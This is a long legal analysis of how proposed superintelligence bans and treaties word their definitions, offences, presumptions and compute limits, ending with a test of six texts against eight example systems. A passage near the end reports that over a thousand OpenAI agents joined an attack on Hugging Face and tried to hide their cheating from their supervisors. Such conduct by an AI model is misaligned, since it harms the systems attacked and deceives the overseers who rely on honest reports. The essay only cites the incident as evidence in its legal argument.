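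A British court can't strike down an Act of Parliament for vagueness. Under the Human Rights Act 1998, it must interpret the Act to fit the European Convention on Human Rights if possible. If that isn't possible, a higher court can declare the Act incompatible with the Convention, but the Act stays in force until Parliament changes it. If the defendant faced life imprisonment, judges would have much less freedom to interpret the wording broadly than they had in *Quintavalle*, the cloned embryo case.

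### Three phrases in court

Suppose a model beats professionals in 15 of 40 fields, and the government charges its developer under the Sanders-Casar summary. The developer would argue that, even with complete test results, it couldn't tell whether 15 fields are "a broad range of domains". If a rival whose model beat professionals in 16 fields wasn't charged, no one could explain why. The developer could cite *United States v. L. Cohen Grocery Co.* (1921), in which the Supreme Court struck down a law against "unjust or unreasonable" prices because shopkeepers couldn't know what a jury would accept.

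The prosecution would reply that the jury has to judge a real system by its results, and that criminal laws often use words like "broad". Someone whose conduct is clearly illegal generally can't argue that the law is vague for someone else, so the government might wait to bring its first case until a model wins in 38 fields. That would be enough for the first conviction, but a developer whose model wins in 15 fields still wouldn't know whether the ban applied.

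A criminal ban that used the phrase "a broad range" without a strong mental element would be at serious risk of being struck down as too vague. The introduced bill reportedly says "most", which is easier to defend, and listing the domains would make it easier still.

The UK bill's phrase "can cause serious damage" is partly safe from a vagueness challenge. The Computer Misuse Act 1990, as amended in 2015, already allows life imprisonment for an unauthorised act that causes, or creates a significant risk of, serious damage to national security. Prosecutors could use this to show that a jury can decide what "serious damage" means.

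They would have more trouble with "can". The Computer Misuse Act requires an actual intrusion that the defendant knew was unauthorised, so a jury can examine what the hacker did and what followed. Clause 3 of ControlAI's draft depends on what a system might do under unspecified conditions, against defences that the intelligence services keep secret. *Cantoni* relies on a good lawyer being able to assess the risk, but no lawyer could find out how strong those defences are. A British court might respond by convicting only when a system's ability was obvious, which would leave the ban in force but narrow it considerably.

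"Material autonomy" seems the vaguest of the three phrases. Clause 6 requires a person to approve the research methods before each "material stage". If an engineer accepts a coding assistant's suggestion to use a different training method, whether she approved it in advance depends on when the stage began.

A developer unsure whether its agents are working with "material autonomy" can stop them, have a qualified person review their plan, and record the approval before they continue. This takes time, but it doesn't require anyone to predict what the model could do to the British state. A company unsure about "a broad range" or "can cause serious damage" can take no precaution short of not building the model. "Material autonomy" is therefore the easiest of the three terms to defend, provided that the Act defines "stage".

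### The mental elements in the UK bill

ControlAI's draft contains several offences, with different mental elements and very different penalties:

| Offence | What the prosecution must prove about the defendant's mind | Maximum for an individual |
|---|---|---|
| Activities designed to develop or facilitate superintelligence (clause 7) | Intention | Life |
| Activities that risk developing or facilitating it (clause 7) | Reckless disregard | Life |
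| Deploying or operating it (clause 9) | Intention | Life |
| Automated AI research (clause 14) | Intention | Life |
| Failing to take prescribed precautions (clause 13) | Nothing, but a reasonable excuse is a defence | Fine |
| Defying a suspension notice or emergency direction (clause 30) | Nothing, but a reasonable excuse is a defence | Two years |

The word "intentionally" in clauses 9 and 14 doesn't settle whether a company that intends to operate its model must also know that the model is a superintelligence. English courts presume that Parliament doesn't want to punish people who lacked a guilty mind. In *Sweet v Parsley* (1969), the House of Lords quashed the conviction of a teacher who had let a farmhouse to tenants without knowing that they smoked cannabis there. A court would probably require the company to know at least the facts that made its model illegal. The drafter should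 state this requirement, because a developer shouldn't have to depend on a presumption when the penalty is life imprisonment.

Clause 8 defines reckless disregard more harshly than English criminal law usually does. In *R v G* (2003), two boys aged 11 and 12 set fire to newspapers behind a shop and caused about £1 million of damage. The Lords quashed their convictions because recklessness in that offence required them to have been aware of the risk. Under clause 8, a defendant would show reckless disregard if they "failed to give due consideration" to a risk that a reasonable person with the same expertise and resources would have taken seriously. That is close to negligence, and the offence carries a life sentence.

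The available defences don't help much. Under clause 7(3), good intentions, voluntary safety codes and the fact that the work was part of other research are no defence to the intentional offence. Oddly, that clause doesn't apply to the reckless offence, so a defendant could still argue that a reasonable person would have run the risk for the sake of a medical breakthrough. Under clause 8(4), a court deciding whether a developer was reckless gives no credit for precautions that only manage the dangers of a superintelligence, such as keeping it on a sealed server.

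The defence for individuals in clause 22 fails if they could reasonably have known that their activities "would or might" amount to an offence. The word "might" means that a defendant can lose the defence because the law is unclear. If a lawyer tells an engineer that clause 6 might cover her experiment and she goes ahead, she knows that her work might be an offence and has probably lost the defence. A colleague who never asked could be in a better position, though the defence also requires him to have taken all reasonable steps, and he would have to explain why asking a lawyer wasn't one of them. Deleting "or might" would fix this.

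### Whether presumptions cure vagueness

A prosecutor would find it hard to prove a substantial risk of developing superintelligence. Clause 8(2) avoids the problem by presuming that risk when the defendant's activities are materially connected with a material improvement in a precursor skill, such as hacking.

This moves the vagueness to the word "material", which depends on expert judgement. The rule is still clearer, because a developer can test its model's hacking skill and ask an expert about the result. But the presumption may be false. If a start-up's weak model solved one of 200 hacking tasks last month and solves nine this month, an expert might call the improvement material. Nobody would think the start-up was close to superintelligence, but the court would have to start by presuming a substantial risk.

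The start-up could offer evidence of how weak its model is, but it is unclear whether clause 8(2) allows rebuttal. If the presumption is conclusive, superintelligence has no bearing on the question of risk, and the offence amounts to improving a hacking model without proper care. Parliament could create that offence openly and choose a suitable penalty. The European Court of Human Rights accepts presumptions in criminal cases only within reasonable limits, and a conclusive one that leads to a life sentence would be hard to justify. US courts are stricter, because the jury must find every element of a crime beyond reasonable doubt.

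Clause 8(3) adds a second presumption. If a developer fails to take a prescribed precaution and the failure is materially connected with the risk, the developer is presumed reckless unless there is evidence to the contrary. Suppose an engineer forgets to filter some hacking manuals out of the training data and the model gets much better at hacking. She could receive a fine under clause 13, but with both presumptions in clause 8, the same mistake could support a charge that carries life imprisonment.

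The bill lets the prosecutor decide which charge to bring and gives no guidance on how to choose. Each offence may be fairly clear, but the power to choose between them creates much the same risk of arbitrary enforcement as a vague definition does. The drafter could reduce that risk by requiring proof under clause 7 that the developer knew of the danger, and leaving careless mistakes to clause 13.

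### Requiring knowledge

Both bans would be easier to defend if they required the prosecution to prove what the developer knew. Reason reports that the criminal penalties in the Sanders-Casar bill extend to reckless violations. In US law, recklessness usually means consciously ignoring a substantial risk. If a definition is unclear, a developer might be reckless just for noticing the uncertainty and carrying on.

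A narrower clause might read:

> A person commits an offence only if that person knows that the system has a capability listed in the Schedule, or believes that it very probably has one and deliberately avoids finding out.

The second half stops a company from protecting itself by refusing to test its model. It doesn't cover a company that never considers the danger, so the law would need a separate duty to test, with civil penalties.

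A drafter could go further and require the defendant to know that the conduct was illegal. In *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court read the word "willfully" to impose this requirement in the law against splitting up cash transactions to avoid reporting rules. It overturned the conviction of a gambler who had bought a series of cheques for less than $10,000 each to pay a casino debt. The requirement made prosecution harder, and Congress removed it within the year. In an AI ban, it would protect developers who honestly believed their work was legal, but it would also protect a reckless developer that relied on an overly optimistic legal opinion.

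### Advance rulings and licences

A company could also ask the government whether a plan is legal before acting on it. Under the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, which bans bribing foreign officials, an American company can describe a planned transaction to the attorney general and receive an opinion within 30 days. If the opinion is favourable, a court will presume the transaction was legal unless the government proves otherwise.

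For AI, the company would describe the model's size, training method and expected capabilities, and the agency would say whether the project was lawful. The ruling should cover only the project described and should lapse if tests reveal unexpected abilities. The main drawback is that the agency has to judge a model before it exists. If the agency misjudges the model, a company may lawfully build something dangerous. Companies may also hesitate to give officials their research plans, especially if an unfavourable answer could later be used as evidence that they acted knowingly.

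The UK bill would have to create such a system expressly. In 2001, the Lords held that the Director of Public Prosecutions couldn't promise not to prosecute Diane Pretty's husband if he helped her to die, because the Director had no power to excuse a future crime. A developer therefore couldn't safely rely on an informal assurance from a Home Office official when training a large model.

A licence can work as a safe harbour, so that a developer who follows its conditions commits no offence. ControlAI's draft has no safe harbour. Complying with its precaution rules is not a defence, although breaking them is evidence of recklessness. The closest provision is clause 23, which requires the Home Secretary to set up a self-reporting system so that people aren't afraid to disclose accidents. The Home Secretary has six months from Royal Assent to do this, but the Act takes effect after three. A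 developer that discovered an accidental breach in the fourth month might have to choose between reporting a serious crime without protection and hiding it.

Stan reports that the Sanders-Casar bill would immediately pause work on systems trained with 10^25 or more operations, and would later require a federal charter for any company wanting to build or sell advanced AI. The threshold gives developers clear notice of when the pause applies, but they have less notice of when it ends, because that depends on the new department being "fully staffed" and having set clear rules. The Act should say that the pause ends on a date published by the department.

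Congress could also make the charter a safe harbour from the precursor offences, as long as the company followed its conditions. Developers with a charter would know what they could legally do, but a weak charter would make dangerous work legal. Small companies and universities without a charter would not be protected, so the criminal definition would still have to be clear enough for them to follow.

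### Orders first, crimes for defying them

The clearest criminal offence is disobeying an order that names the system and specifies what must be done with it. If someone continued a training run after receiving an order to stop it, a court could convict them without deciding what "superintelligence" means. Several bills, including the AI Kill Switch Act, already include powers to issue such orders.

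The vagueness is then in the agency's decision to issue the order. That is an improvement because the company can challenge the decision without first risking prison. But it may not be enough if the order could destroy the company. In *Dimaya*, Justice Gorsuch argued that civil laws should be as clear as criminal ones when they threaten people's homes or livelihoods. A court that agreed with him might apply the strict test to the "corporate death penalty" even if Congress called it civil.

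An agency also can't stop a project it doesn't know about, so the law would need a precise reporting duty, such as one making it a crime to knowingly start a training run above 10^26 operations without telling the agency. A prosecutor could prove that with chip records. A developer using an unusually efficient method might still stay below the threshold, finish a dangerous system and never receive an order.

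For supporters of a ban, this is a serious drawback, because the first superintelligence might escape control before anyone could issue an order. They could use the narrower clause above to keep a separate offence for people who knowingly build one, and rely on orders for everyone else. The penalties in the UK bill would then need to change. Defying an emergency direction now carries at most two years in prison, which may not deter a developer who believes it is months away from the most valuable technology in the world.

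## Wording a definition for a treaty

A national ban on superintelligence applies only to people whom that nation's courts can reach, so a developer could escape it by moving abroad. A treaty could prevent that, but its definitions have to work between governments that don't trust each other.

When two states disagree about a treaty, often nobody decides who is right, whereas a court would settle a disagreement between a company and a prosecutor about a statute. The International Court of Justice can hear a dispute only if both states have consented, and the main draft treaties on superintelligence don't require that consent.

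Translation causes further disputes because many treaties exist in several languages, each with equal legal force. In 1999, the International Court of Justice ordered the United States to delay the execution of Walter LaGrand, a German citizen, but Arizona executed him anyway. The English text of the Court's statute refers to interim measures that "ought to be taken", which sounds like advice, while the French "doivent être prises" means that they must be taken. In 2001, the Court read the two texts in light of their common purpose and held that such orders are binding.

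A single small word could also change which systems an AI treaty covers. If the treaty defined superintelligence by what a system "could" do, a Chinese translator would have to choose between a word meaning that the system is able to do something and a word meaning that it might do it. The second would cover far more systems.

Each government also has to be able to detect a breach from outside. A definition based on test results works poorly for this, because a state would have to give its rival access to its best model to prove that it had complied.

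### An unprovable definition and a presumption

The most detailed draft treaty comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* appeared in September 2025 alongside the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Scher and colleagues published a revised version in November 2025, in which the treaty would begin as an agreement between the United States and China. MIRI's *Summary* followed in May 2026.

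Both versions define superintelligence as AI with enough superhuman cognitive ability to "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". Like other definitions based on harm, this one describes the feared outcome, but it is nearly impossible to prove that a system meets it, because the only conclusive evidence would be the destruction itself.

The treaty deals with this through a presumption. If AI development exceeds the treaty's training limits and the technical body hasn't explicitly authorised it, the other parties must assume that it aims at superintelligence.

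Suppose a whistleblower reveals that a government has secretly trained a model with three times the permitted number of operations. Article I forbids states to "seek to develop" superintelligence. Under the presumption, an accuser has to show only that the run exceeded the limit and that nobody had authorised it, instead of having to show what the model could do or what the government intended. Chip records and electricity use can help to prove the size of the run, and the technical body's files can prove that it was unauthorised.

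The presumption concerns the developer's aim, so it applies even if the model turns out to be weak. Article XII lets states take "Protective Actions" against activities aimed at superintelligence, which can include sabotage and, as a last resort, military strikes. If a state trained an oversized weather model without permission, the others would have to assume that it was seeking superintelligence. Any response would still have to be necessary and proportionate. The draft doesn't give the accused state a way to rebut the presumption, but it should, because the response could be so severe.

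The presumption also applies only to breaches of the training limits, so it doesn't help against a state that secretly develops better algorithms using small, lawful training runs. That state might be breaking the separate ban on research, but an accuser invoking Article XII would have to prove the state's aim without the presumption.

### The training limits

The November draft bans any training run above 10^24 operations. It also bans using more than 10^23 operations to train an existing model further, because between 50 and 100 models had already passed 10^24 by mid-2025, by Scher and colleagues' count, and many of them are free to download. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 are subject to monitoring and may use only techniques on an approved list. Smaller runs are unrestricted.

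The drafters would prefer to limit models' abilities, but nobody can measure those before training, so they limit training compute instead and describe their numbers as guesses. They set the limit below what developers were already using because they don't know how much compute would be dangerous. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, compares AI development to driving towards a cliff edge in fog. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 operations to train.

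The counting rule is stricter than the European Commission's. A state must count the total operations or the equivalent number of 16-bit operations, whichever is higher. Switching from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers therefore doesn't lower the count, and a 32-bit operation presumably counts as two.

The rule for the middle band is less clear. Scher and colleagues write in their overview that coalition authorities must approve these runs, but their notes on the training article describe "reporting but not approval". If only reporting is required, a state that reports a run, hears nothing and starts training has complied. If approval is required, the same state has broken the limits, and the rest of the world must assume that it is building superintelligence.

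Scher and colleagues also acknowledge that their definition of AI, adapted from a US whistleblower bill, may be too broad. They want to refine it to clearly exclude spellcheckers and image recognition.

### Which research to forbid

Because better algorithms weaken any limit on computing power, the draft restricts research as well. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. The two versions restrict research in very different ways.

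The version in *If Anyone Builds It* restricts research that improves "methods used to create frontier models" if the improvement would make models more capable or make AI more efficient to develop, deploy or use. It defines those methods to include architectures, data curation and training algorithms, among other things, but not prompting. A graduate student who found a slightly better way to remove duplicates from training data could be doing restricted research. The book version also restricts research into any kind of AI other than machine learning, which, read literally, includes the rule-based programs that universities have studied since the 1950s.

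The November version is narrower. It restricts only research that would materially advance towards superintelligence or undermine verification. Improvements to training methods count if they would "significantly" increase capabilities towards superintelligent performance or "dramatically" reduce the computing power required. (The old definition of "methods used to create frontier models" is still in Article II, apparently left over from the earlier draft.)

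This exempts the graduate student, but it may also exempt the steady progress the drafters want to stop. Suppose a laboratory finds a method that cuts the operations needed by 20%. Few people would call that dramatic. Five such methods, used together, would cut the total by about two-thirds (0.8^5 ≈ 0.33), which is roughly a year of progress at the historical rate. A drafter could fix this by counting related improvements together, much as a bank adds up one customer's cash deposits.

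The narrower version also permits research on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis and "scientific discovery", if the research doesn't advance general abilities towards superintelligence. AI research is a science, so a company building an AI system to design and run AI experiments could at least argue that the system was a tool for scientific discovery and that its work was exempt.

Both versions leave the details to a Research Controls division, which would classify restricted research as "controlled", meaning that officials monitor it, or "banned". States couldn't fund, teach or publish banned research. Critics have objected that a committee would have to decide what counts as dangerous, under heavy pressure to decide that very little does. The drafters have conceded that they don't yet have good answers about the details. Researchers have since listed 28 possible ways to verify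 a research ban, but they haven't specified what it would forbid.

One suggestion is to allow only research on a declared, specific task, and to ban any method that also works well in other fields. The transformer, the design behind most current language models, shows how hard this would be. Google researchers introduced it in 2017 for a specific task, machine translation. It turned out to work in almost every field, and by an estimate that Scher and colleagues cite, it cut the computing power needed about sevenfold. The rule would have banned it only after people had tried it in other fields, and by then the paper was public.

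Verification is also difficult, and Scher calls it one of the plan's weak points, though he is encouraged by how few people inspectors would have to follow. He estimates that the top AI companies have 1,000 or 2,000 technical staff, and that a wider count including hardware companies might reach 100,000. Inspectors could interview these people and track where they work. That would help much less if AI systems did most of the research, because inspectors would have to find out what existing models were working on.

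### Who can change the definitions

States usually take years to amend a treaty, and sometimes fail. The November draft avoids this for technical matters by letting a Coalition Technical Body change the training limits, the size of a covered chip cluster and the boundaries of restricted research, subject to a veto by the Executive Council. The council's initial members are the United States and China. In an emergency, the technical body's director can change key thresholds immediately, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it. More fundamental amendments need the council's consensus, and all parties meet every three years to review the agreement.

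The book version has a council of 15 states, which decides most matters by majority. A quorum is two-thirds of the members, or ten states, so six votes could approve a new training limit for the whole world. Under the November version, neither superpower can be outvoted, but Britain or India would have to follow limits it had no vote on.

The two-member council has a more serious problem. It also settles disputes and approves surprise inspections, which need consensus, so if the United States suspected a secret data centre in China, China could block the inspection. Scher and colleagues expect both countries to rely on their own intelligence services as well, which would reduce the harm. A better rule would exclude the suspected state from the vote, although neither government may be willing to sign a treaty that included it.

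### The 2023 draft for a compute cap

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) relies more directly on numbers. States would ban AI systems above a "Moratorium Threshold" of 10^24 operations and regulate those above a "Danger Threshold" of 10^21. At the speed that Scher and colleagues assume, 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips could reach the lower threshold in under 18 hours. Many university projects would therefore need safeguards such as risk assessments.

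| | Miotti, 2023 | Scher and colleagues, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Banned training | Above 10^24 operations | Above 10^24, or 10^23 for existing models |
| Oversight starts at | 10^21 | 10^22 |
| Operations counted | 32-bit floating-point | The higher of two counts |
| Existing models above 10^24 | Nobody may possess or use them | Monitored use can continue |
| Superintelligence | Exceeds humans in most or all domains | Could destroy humanity |
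| Breaking the limit proves an aim? | No | Yes, by presumption |
| Disputes | Negotiation or other peaceful means | The Executive Council |

Miotti's treaty would also ban human-level AI and superintelligence, regardless of the compute thresholds, and it defines both by comparison with people. A state that built a superintelligence with fewer than 10^24 operations would break the treaty, but its accusers would have to prove that the system outperformed humans in most domains. Other states could therefore readily enforce only the compute cap.

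The cap has a serious drafting fault because the draft defines floating-point operations as "single-precision (32-bit)" ones, and developers now do most of their training with 16-bit or shorter numbers. On a literal reading, a state could train an enormous model and report almost no operations.

Miotti calls the thresholds "imperfect proxies" and would have states review them in Geneva at least once a year. The draft sets no voting rule for those meetings, and it leaves the agency that would adjust the thresholds to later negotiations. Until that agency existed, one reluctant government might be able to block any change.

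### Chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, defines chemical weapons mainly by purpose. A toxic chemical is a weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry, medicine or protection against chemical attack, and holds types and quantities that fit that purpose. A waterworks can therefore store tonnes of chlorine, but the same chlorine becomes a chemical weapon if a soldier packs it into a bomb.

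The Convention also lists chemicals in three schedules. These determine what states must declare and what inspectors routinely check, but they don't limit the ban. In March 2018, somebody used a Novichok nerve agent to poison Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter in Salisbury, England. Novichoks weren't on the schedules, but using one as a weapon was already illegal because of the purpose test. States agreed to add them in November 2019, and the change took effect in June 2020. If the Convention had banned only listed chemicals, Novichoks would have remained legal for more than two years after the attack.

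An AI treaty could follow the same arrangement. Inspectors could use a list of restricted training methods to decide where to look, and the general ban would still cover unlisted methods.

The purpose test itself is less suited to superintelligence. Companies that hope to build superintelligence generally want to cure diseases or make money, which are peaceful purposes. If MIRI is right that building it with present methods would probably end in catastrophe, those intentions wouldn't reduce the danger.

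The requirement that quantities fit the purpose is more promising. Suppose a company declares that it is training a model to recognise crop diseases, but it uses 5 × 10^23 operations and most of the text on the internet. Neither fits the declared purpose, so inspectors would have reason to ask questions without knowing what the model can do. This resembles MIRI's presumption, except that the company gets a chance to explain.

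Exemptions based on purpose can also cause long disputes. The Convention permits some toxic chemicals for law enforcement. In 2002, Russian forces pumped an incapacitating gas into a Moscow theatre to end a hostage siege, and more than 120 hostages died. The parties took until 2021 to declare, by a divided vote, that spraying such chemicals is not a legitimate form of law enforcement. The exemption for "scientific discovery" in the November draft could start a similar dispute, and AI researchers would probably go ahead with the disputed work before it was settled.

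### The nuclear test ban

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans nuclear weapon tests and "any other nuclear explosion" without defining an explosion. The nuclear powers at first wanted different allowances for very small tests, but they settled on none, a standard known as "zero yield". American officials thought a technical definition was unnecessary and would probably cause problems, since any list of forbidden experiments might suggest that the rest were allowed.

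The United States understands zero yield to forbid any experiment that produces a self-sustaining chain reaction, however brief. In 2019, the head of the US Defense Intelligence Agency said that Russia was probably not meeting that standard, which Russia denied. Sensors around the world can detect a normal nuclear test, but not one with the force of a few kilograms of explosive. Outsiders therefore can't easily tell whether Russia has broken the rule, reads it differently or has complied. The treaty has never entered into force, partly because the United States and China haven't ratified it.

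Leaving "explosion" undefined has caused trouble only in borderline cases. Nobody doubted that North Korea's underground blasts were nuclear explosions. "Superintelligence" has no such agreed examples, so leaving it undefined would cause disputes over central cases as well as borderline ones.

States can still argue over whether a numerical limit has been broken if they haven't agreed on how to measure it. Scher and colleagues cite the 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which capped underground tests at 150 kilotons, as a precedent for their training limits. In the 1980s, the US government said the Soviet Union had probably exceeded the cap, but many seismologists thought the government had misjudged how shock waves travel through the rock at the Soviet test site. The two countries later agreed on better ways to measure the explosions. An AI treaty should settle how to count operations before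 anyone has a reason to dispute the total.

### From treaty to criminal law

A treaty binds governments, so each one usually has to pass its own law before it can punish an engineer. The November draft requires states to create penalties for restricted research but leaves them to define the offences. The simplest approach is to copy the treaty's definitions into the criminal code, as the United States did with chemical weapons in 1998.

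The result was *Bond v. United States* (2014). Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist in Pennsylvania, discovered that her husband had fathered a child with her friend. She spread irritant chemicals on the friend's car door, mailbox and doorknob, and the friend burned her thumb. Federal prosecutors charged Bond with using a chemical weapon. The chemicals were toxic and her purpose wasn't peaceful, so she fell within the words of the Act. The Supreme Court overturned her conviction because Congress hadn't clearly meant the Act to cover a local assault, though three justices thought the wording plainly covered her.

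Governments can ignore trivial breaches of a treaty, but prosecutors might pursue similar breaches of a criminal law. If a criminal code copied the November draft's broad definition of AI and its ban on "teaching" and "publishing" forbidden research, it could apply to a university lecturer. In the United States, such a ban might also violate the First Amendment. Scher points out that the courts have never settled whether the government can restrict nuclear research in this way.

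Changes to the limits create another problem. If the technical body's director lowered the training limit overnight, an engineer in the middle of a lawful run could wake up as a criminal, quite apart from whether national law lets a foreign official define a crime. The treaty could deal with these points as follows:

> (1) No Party may develop artificial superintelligence by any method, or permit anyone in its jurisdiction to do so.
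>
> (2) A Party breaches this Agreement if it conducts or permits a training run above the limits in Annex A without authorisation, whatever the purpose of the run.
>
> (3) The other Parties may presume that such a run aims at artificial superintelligence unless, within five days of a request, the responsible Party gives inspectors the code, data and model, and these show another purpose.
>
> (4) Annex B lists research that Parties must declare. Research that Annex B omits may still breach paragraph (1).
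>
> (5) When the limits in Annex A fall, each Party must immediately order affected training runs to stop. It may punish a person for exceeding the new limits only if that person disobeys the order or starts a run after the Party has published the change.

Paragraph (3) would let the owner of the weather model show that the model is harmless. A dishonest government might use the five days to invent records, but inspectors could rerun part of the declared training and check whether the result matched, a method the November draft already allows for monitored chips. The paragraph would help least with military projects. A government might refuse to show a rival its code even if the model was harmless, and the other parties would then have to decide how much to infer from the refusal.

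## Trying the published definitions on the same eight systems

A drafter can find many faults in a definition before anyone enacts it by applying the words to particular systems, much as a programmer runs new code on test cases. The test has four steps:

1. Write down a set of systems, with the facts that might matter under the definition.
2. Decide which of them the law is meant to reach.
3. Apply the words literally to each one.
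4. Count the wrong inclusions and the omissions.

Step 2 should come before step 3, because people who know what a text covers tend to decide that it covers the right things. Ideally, two people who had no part in the drafting do step 3 separately. If they reasonably reach opposite verdicts from the same facts, the case is undecidable, which is a fault in the wording.

### The systems and the texts

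The first system exists, and the others are invented or simplified.

- **Public model:** the strongest model on sale. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives scores of 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, 99.9% on the puzzles of ARC-AGI-3, and 100% on ExploitBench, a hacking test. Its training compute is assumed to exceed 10^26 operations.
- **Unreleased model:** beats leading specialists in more than half of all cognitive fields, works for weeks without help and has rewritten some of its own software. It took 3 × 10^26 operations to train.
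- **Agent team:** rented copies of the public model that do AI research. Managers approve the goals but not each stage. The team runs 500 experiments a month, each using 5 × 10^21 operations.
- **Protein model:** superhuman at designing proteins and useless at everything else, trained with 2 × 10^24 operations.
- **University project:** students tune a model with 8 billion parameters on 100 million tokens, which takes about 5 × 10^18 operations. An AI agent chooses some of the training methods overnight.
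- **Hacking model:** a small open-weight model, meaning one that anybody can download, to which somebody has given hacking tools. It can break into poorly protected networks.
- **Joined models:** three firms' specialised models, each trained with 6 × 10^25 operations. A fourth firm rents and connects them to run a freight business, and together they can do whatever the unreleased model can.
- **Future system:** outperforms every expert at everything, and is assumed to have taken more than 10^26 operations to train.

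The six texts are the superintelligence definition in S. 2938, the first test in the Sanders-Casar summary, clauses 3 and 6 of the UK bill, MIRI's definition with its presumption, and a bare threshold of 10^26 operations for any one model. MIRI's wording comes from *Article II* of If Anyone Builds It. The comparison assumes that the regulations clause 6 needs to take effect are in place.

The comparison treats each text as a standalone ban that took effect before any of the systems existed. This is a harsh test for S. 2938, which uses its definition only for reports. Each verdict applies to whoever built or assembled the system, so the freight firm isn't responsible for its suppliers. Where a text compares AI with humans, the human standard is an ordinary professional.

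| System | S. 2938 | Sanders-Casar | UK clause 3 | UK clause 6 | MIRI | 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public model | Undecidable | Caught † | Undecidable | Undecidable | Caught | Caught † |
| Unreleased model | Caught | Caught | Undecidable | Undecidable | Caught | Caught † |
| Agent team | Undecidable | Caught † | Undecidable | Caught | Not caught † | Not caught † |
| Protein model | Not caught | Not caught | Not caught | Not caught | Caught † | Not caught † |
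| University project | Not caught | Not caught † | Not caught | Undecidable | Not caught | Not caught |
| Hacking model | Not caught | Not caught † | Undecidable | Not caught | Not caught | Not caught |
| Joined models | Undecidable | Undecidable | Undecidable | Not caught | Undecidable | Not caught † |
| Future system | Caught | Caught | Caught | Undecidable | Caught † | Caught † |

† Depends on an assumed computing figure or on the choice of professionals as the comparator.

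### The surprising verdicts

The definition in the Sanders-Casar summary would ban a product already on sale. OpenAI describes Astra as state of the art in software engineering, science and professional work as well as hacking, which is a broad range on any ordinary reading. It is unclear whether S. 2938 would cover the same product, because the bill has no list of domains and no minimum length for "long stretches of time". By Stan's account, the introduced Sanders-Casar bill also requires capability in most domains or tasks, so it would no longer be possible to decide whether the public model and the agent team are covered.

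A weaker comparator would make the summary's ban much broader. The small models in the university project and the hacking case are general language models, and they might match the *median adult* across a broad range of tasks.

Clause 3 of the UK bill settles only three of the eight cases. It can't settle the case of the hacking model because the damage depends on which networks the model can break into, and this problem will grow. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI, reports in its *Data Insights* that the best open-weight model was six to seven months behind the closed ones at hacking in October 2026. If that gap holds, anyone will be able to download a model that hacks as well as today's best public model by about the middle of 2027.

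Real incidents don't help much with clause 3. More than a thousand OpenAI agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, Axios reported, and they tried to hide their cheating from their supervisors. That is good evidence for the third condition in S. 2938, which concerns human control, but weaker evidence under clause 3, because the authorities listed there include neither OpenAI's staff nor Hugging Face.

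Clause 6 is about objectives, so it might cover the public model because of what OpenAI wanted it for. Latent Space, a newsletter for AI engineers, reports that OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki called Astra the automated research intern he had wanted. But an intern may not have material autonomy. A press account from August 2026, quoted in *GPT 6*, describes a researcher giving Astra an idea, which it implements and tests before returning the results. OpenAI could argue that the researcher specified the objective. The same doubt applies to the unreleased model and the future system.

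MIRI's presumption covers the protein model, which nobody would call a superintelligence, because its 2 × 10^24 operations are twice the limit for a training run. Under Article IV of *If Anyone Builds It*, the executive council could exempt medical technology by a two-thirds vote, but the presumption would apply until it did. If the model had taken a quarter as many operations, the developer's government would only have had to report the run beforehand and hand over the training code. The run would then have counted as approved after 30 days unless the treaty's agency had objected or asked for more time.

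The presumption doesn't cover the agent team, though, because no single experiment comes near the limit. Such work falls under the research restrictions in Article VIII of the *If Anyone Builds It* treaty instead. The joined models are harder to cover because the freight firm has trained nothing, so an accuser would have to prove that the firm's system could destroy humanity.

The bare threshold misses both the agent team and the joined models for similar reasons, and it isn't certain to cover even the public model. OpenAI hasn't published Astra's training compute, and stronger models don't always take more. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 operations in its initial training to continue the trend of earlier GPT models, but OpenAI broke the trend. MIRI's limit of 10^24 operations is much more certain to cover the public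 model. Scher and colleagues estimate that two open-weight models from 2025, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, used about four and five times that much.

### Counting errors under two aims

Whether a verdict is an error depends on what the legislature wants. A legislature with a narrow aim wants to ban the future system and leave the other seven alone.

Under a wide aim, the law would stop development well short of that system. Scher and colleagues favour this aim, partly because once a model can largely automate AI development, the law has to control how people use the model as well as limit training. The wide aim covers the unreleased model, the agent team, the joined models and the future system. It excludes the public model, because a ban would take away a product people already use.

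The totals below count an undecidable case as a failure, because neither the developer nor the enforcer can tell what the law requires.

| Text | Undecidable | Narrow aim: wrongly caught | Narrow aim: missed | Narrow aim: total | Wide aim: wrongly caught | Wide aim: missed | Wide aim: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S. 2938 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Sanders-Casar | 1 | 3 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
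| UK clause 3 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| UK clause 6 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| MIRI | 1 | 3 | 0 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| 10^26 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The bare threshold does best under the narrow aim, and the Sanders-Casar summary does best under the wide one. The summary wrongly includes three systems under the narrow aim, but two of them, the unreleased model and the agent team, become correct inclusions once the legislature wants to stop earlier. The threshold does worse under the wide aim because it misses the agent team and the joined models, which the narrow aim didn't require it to cover.

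If undecidable cases don't count as failures, clause 3 has no failures under either aim, but only because it decides so few cases. Combining it with clause 6, as the UK bill does, decides the case of the agent team but leaves five cases undecidable.

These totals are a poor guide to which law to pass. A law that banned nothing would make one error under the narrow aim, fewer than any of the six texts, but that error would be failing to ban the future system. A drafter should therefore weight some errors more heavily than others, and choose the weights before applying the texts.

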